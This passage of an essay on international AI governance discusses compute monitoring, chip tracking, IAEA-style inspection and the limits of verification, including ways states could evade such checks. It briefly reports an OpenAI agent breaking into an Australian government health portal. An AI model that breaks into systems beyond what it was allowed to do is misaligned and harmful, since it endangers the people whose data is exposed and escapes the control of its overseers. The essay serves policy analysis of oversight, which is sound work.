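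The governments would first locate all the advanced AI chips, then monitor their use so that nobody could secretly train a forbidden model on them. Developers would also have to disclose their research. Kokotajlo wants them to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. If one country cheated, the other should notice in time to respond.

A country could start with a simpler pause of its own. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests temporarily requiring companies to use their chips to serve customers instead of improving models. Suppose a company's chips could produce a trillion words a day, and inspectors confirm that customers receive 950 billion. That leaves at most 5 percent of the computing power for training. Inspectors could calculate this without seeing the company's secret methods, but they would need a reliable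 estimate of how much computing each word takes.

Research transparency would be harder to accept. A developer with better methods would be giving them to its rivals, who would keep what they had learned if the agreement collapsed. But transparency would make a secret loyalty or a dangerous shortcut much harder to hide, and it would weaken the leader's private advantage.

Critics of the plan have focused on politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that an American president can't simply reorganise the industry, because companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the budget, and courts protect property. He adds that the plan ignores the possibility that AI could concentrate even more power in the Chinese party-state. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains how governments would see what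 everyone is doing, but not how they would decide what to allow. One supporter regards this transparency as the main mechanism for deciding on the rules. But two governments can look at the same experiment and disagree about whether it is safe, so they would still need a way to settle such disputes.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends chip tracking, which some people have called Orwellian, as ordinary regulation of an industrial product. That seems right for large data centres, which few people own. The defence would be less convincing if the rules had to cover the chips in home computers, as they eventually might if training became cheap enough.

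### What inspectors could and could not check

The usual model for international inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Belfield proposes an equivalent for AI that would set common testing standards, inspect data centres and share the benefits of AI with its members. He would back it with a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without certified regulation couldn't import advanced chips.

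Belfield argues that training a frontier model takes enormous quantities of equipment and electricity, in answer to critics who say that AI is software and can't be inspected like uranium. Many steps in making the chips also involve only one to three companies, while each item controlled by nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Satellites can spot large data centres, power companies know which sites use unusual amounts of electricity, and customs records show where chips went. Inspectors on site can count the chips and look for tampering. Belfield also describes a remote check in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor can't tell what it is computing.

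The chances of catching a violation depend on how many chips it takes. Laws often measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, and 10²⁶ is a common threshold for a frontier model. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40 percent of that capacity, the time needed in seconds is

10²⁶ / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴).

The run would take about 500 years on 16 chips, the number that Scher and colleagues would let people keep outside monitored sites. But about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. If inspectors missed 1 percent of them, those 160,000 chips could together finish the run in 18 days. Inspectors can therefore ignore small users, but they need very good records of everyone else's chips.

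Enforcement gets harder every year as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, after five years the 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about two years. The agreement would have to lower the permitted number of chips or restrict research on algorithms, which researchers can write on a whiteboard. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less effective if algorithms improved a great deal or developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

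*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) identifies two other difficulties. Inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to steal secrets, and a country can hardly prove that it has no undeclared data centres. In the 1980s, for example, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the agency sought wider powers to visit undeclared sites, but each country had to agree to them.

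Inspection also can't force a government to keep its promise. North Korea expelled inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, so other countries had almost four years to respond. A government that seized a declared data centre with a million H100s could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in three days. A run a hundred times larger would take more than nine months, which leaves more time for diplomacy or sanctions. Chips that stop working without regular permission from both sides would help, if nobody found a way to disable the lock.

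Belfield considers the IAEA a success and notes that 92 percent of UN members belong to it. Membership overstates that success, since India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the agency and have nuclear weapons. The better evidence is that only nine countries have such weapons, though alliances and the difficulty of making a bomb also helped keep that number low.

### Countries without frontier developers

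According to VOA, Australia said in the autumn of 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. Australia has no frontier developer and is not part of the US–China incident channel. Most countries are in a similar or worse position. The UN's advisory body on AI examined seven international AI governance initiatives in 2024 and found that only seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

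These countries object that they share the risk of a catastrophe but have no say in the decision to take it. A slowdown arranged by the United States and China might protect them, but it could also delay medicines or keep them dependent on two suppliers. Amodei's coalition would offer them chips and security if they met its standards. By the earlier definition of consensus, a country that joined because it couldn't otherwise buy chips would be complying rather than agreeing. The Netherlands can bargain because its companies make essential equipment, but Kenya has no comparable leverage.

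The United Nations offers these countries information and a chance to speak. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence but may not tell governments what to do, and the Dialogue can't bind a company or a state. In September 2025 a White House official told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI. The United States voted against the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

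The panel could still be useful, because a government without its own AI institute would otherwise have to rely on what developers and the great powers choose to tell it. Poorer countries also want access to the technology. Belfield's agency would have a duty to provide it, as the IAEA does for nuclear medicine and energy. Before the 2025 AI summit in Paris, the summit's head called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, which is less than a thousandth of what the five largest data-centre companies were expected to invest in 2026.

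A developer could treat these countries better without a treaty. It could tell any government promptly when its AI has broken into that country's computers, share the evidence, and pay for the damage. It could also give the UN's panel the same test results it gives the US government. China and the United States could open their incident channel to any country affected by an accident, which would warn Australia without giving it a veto.
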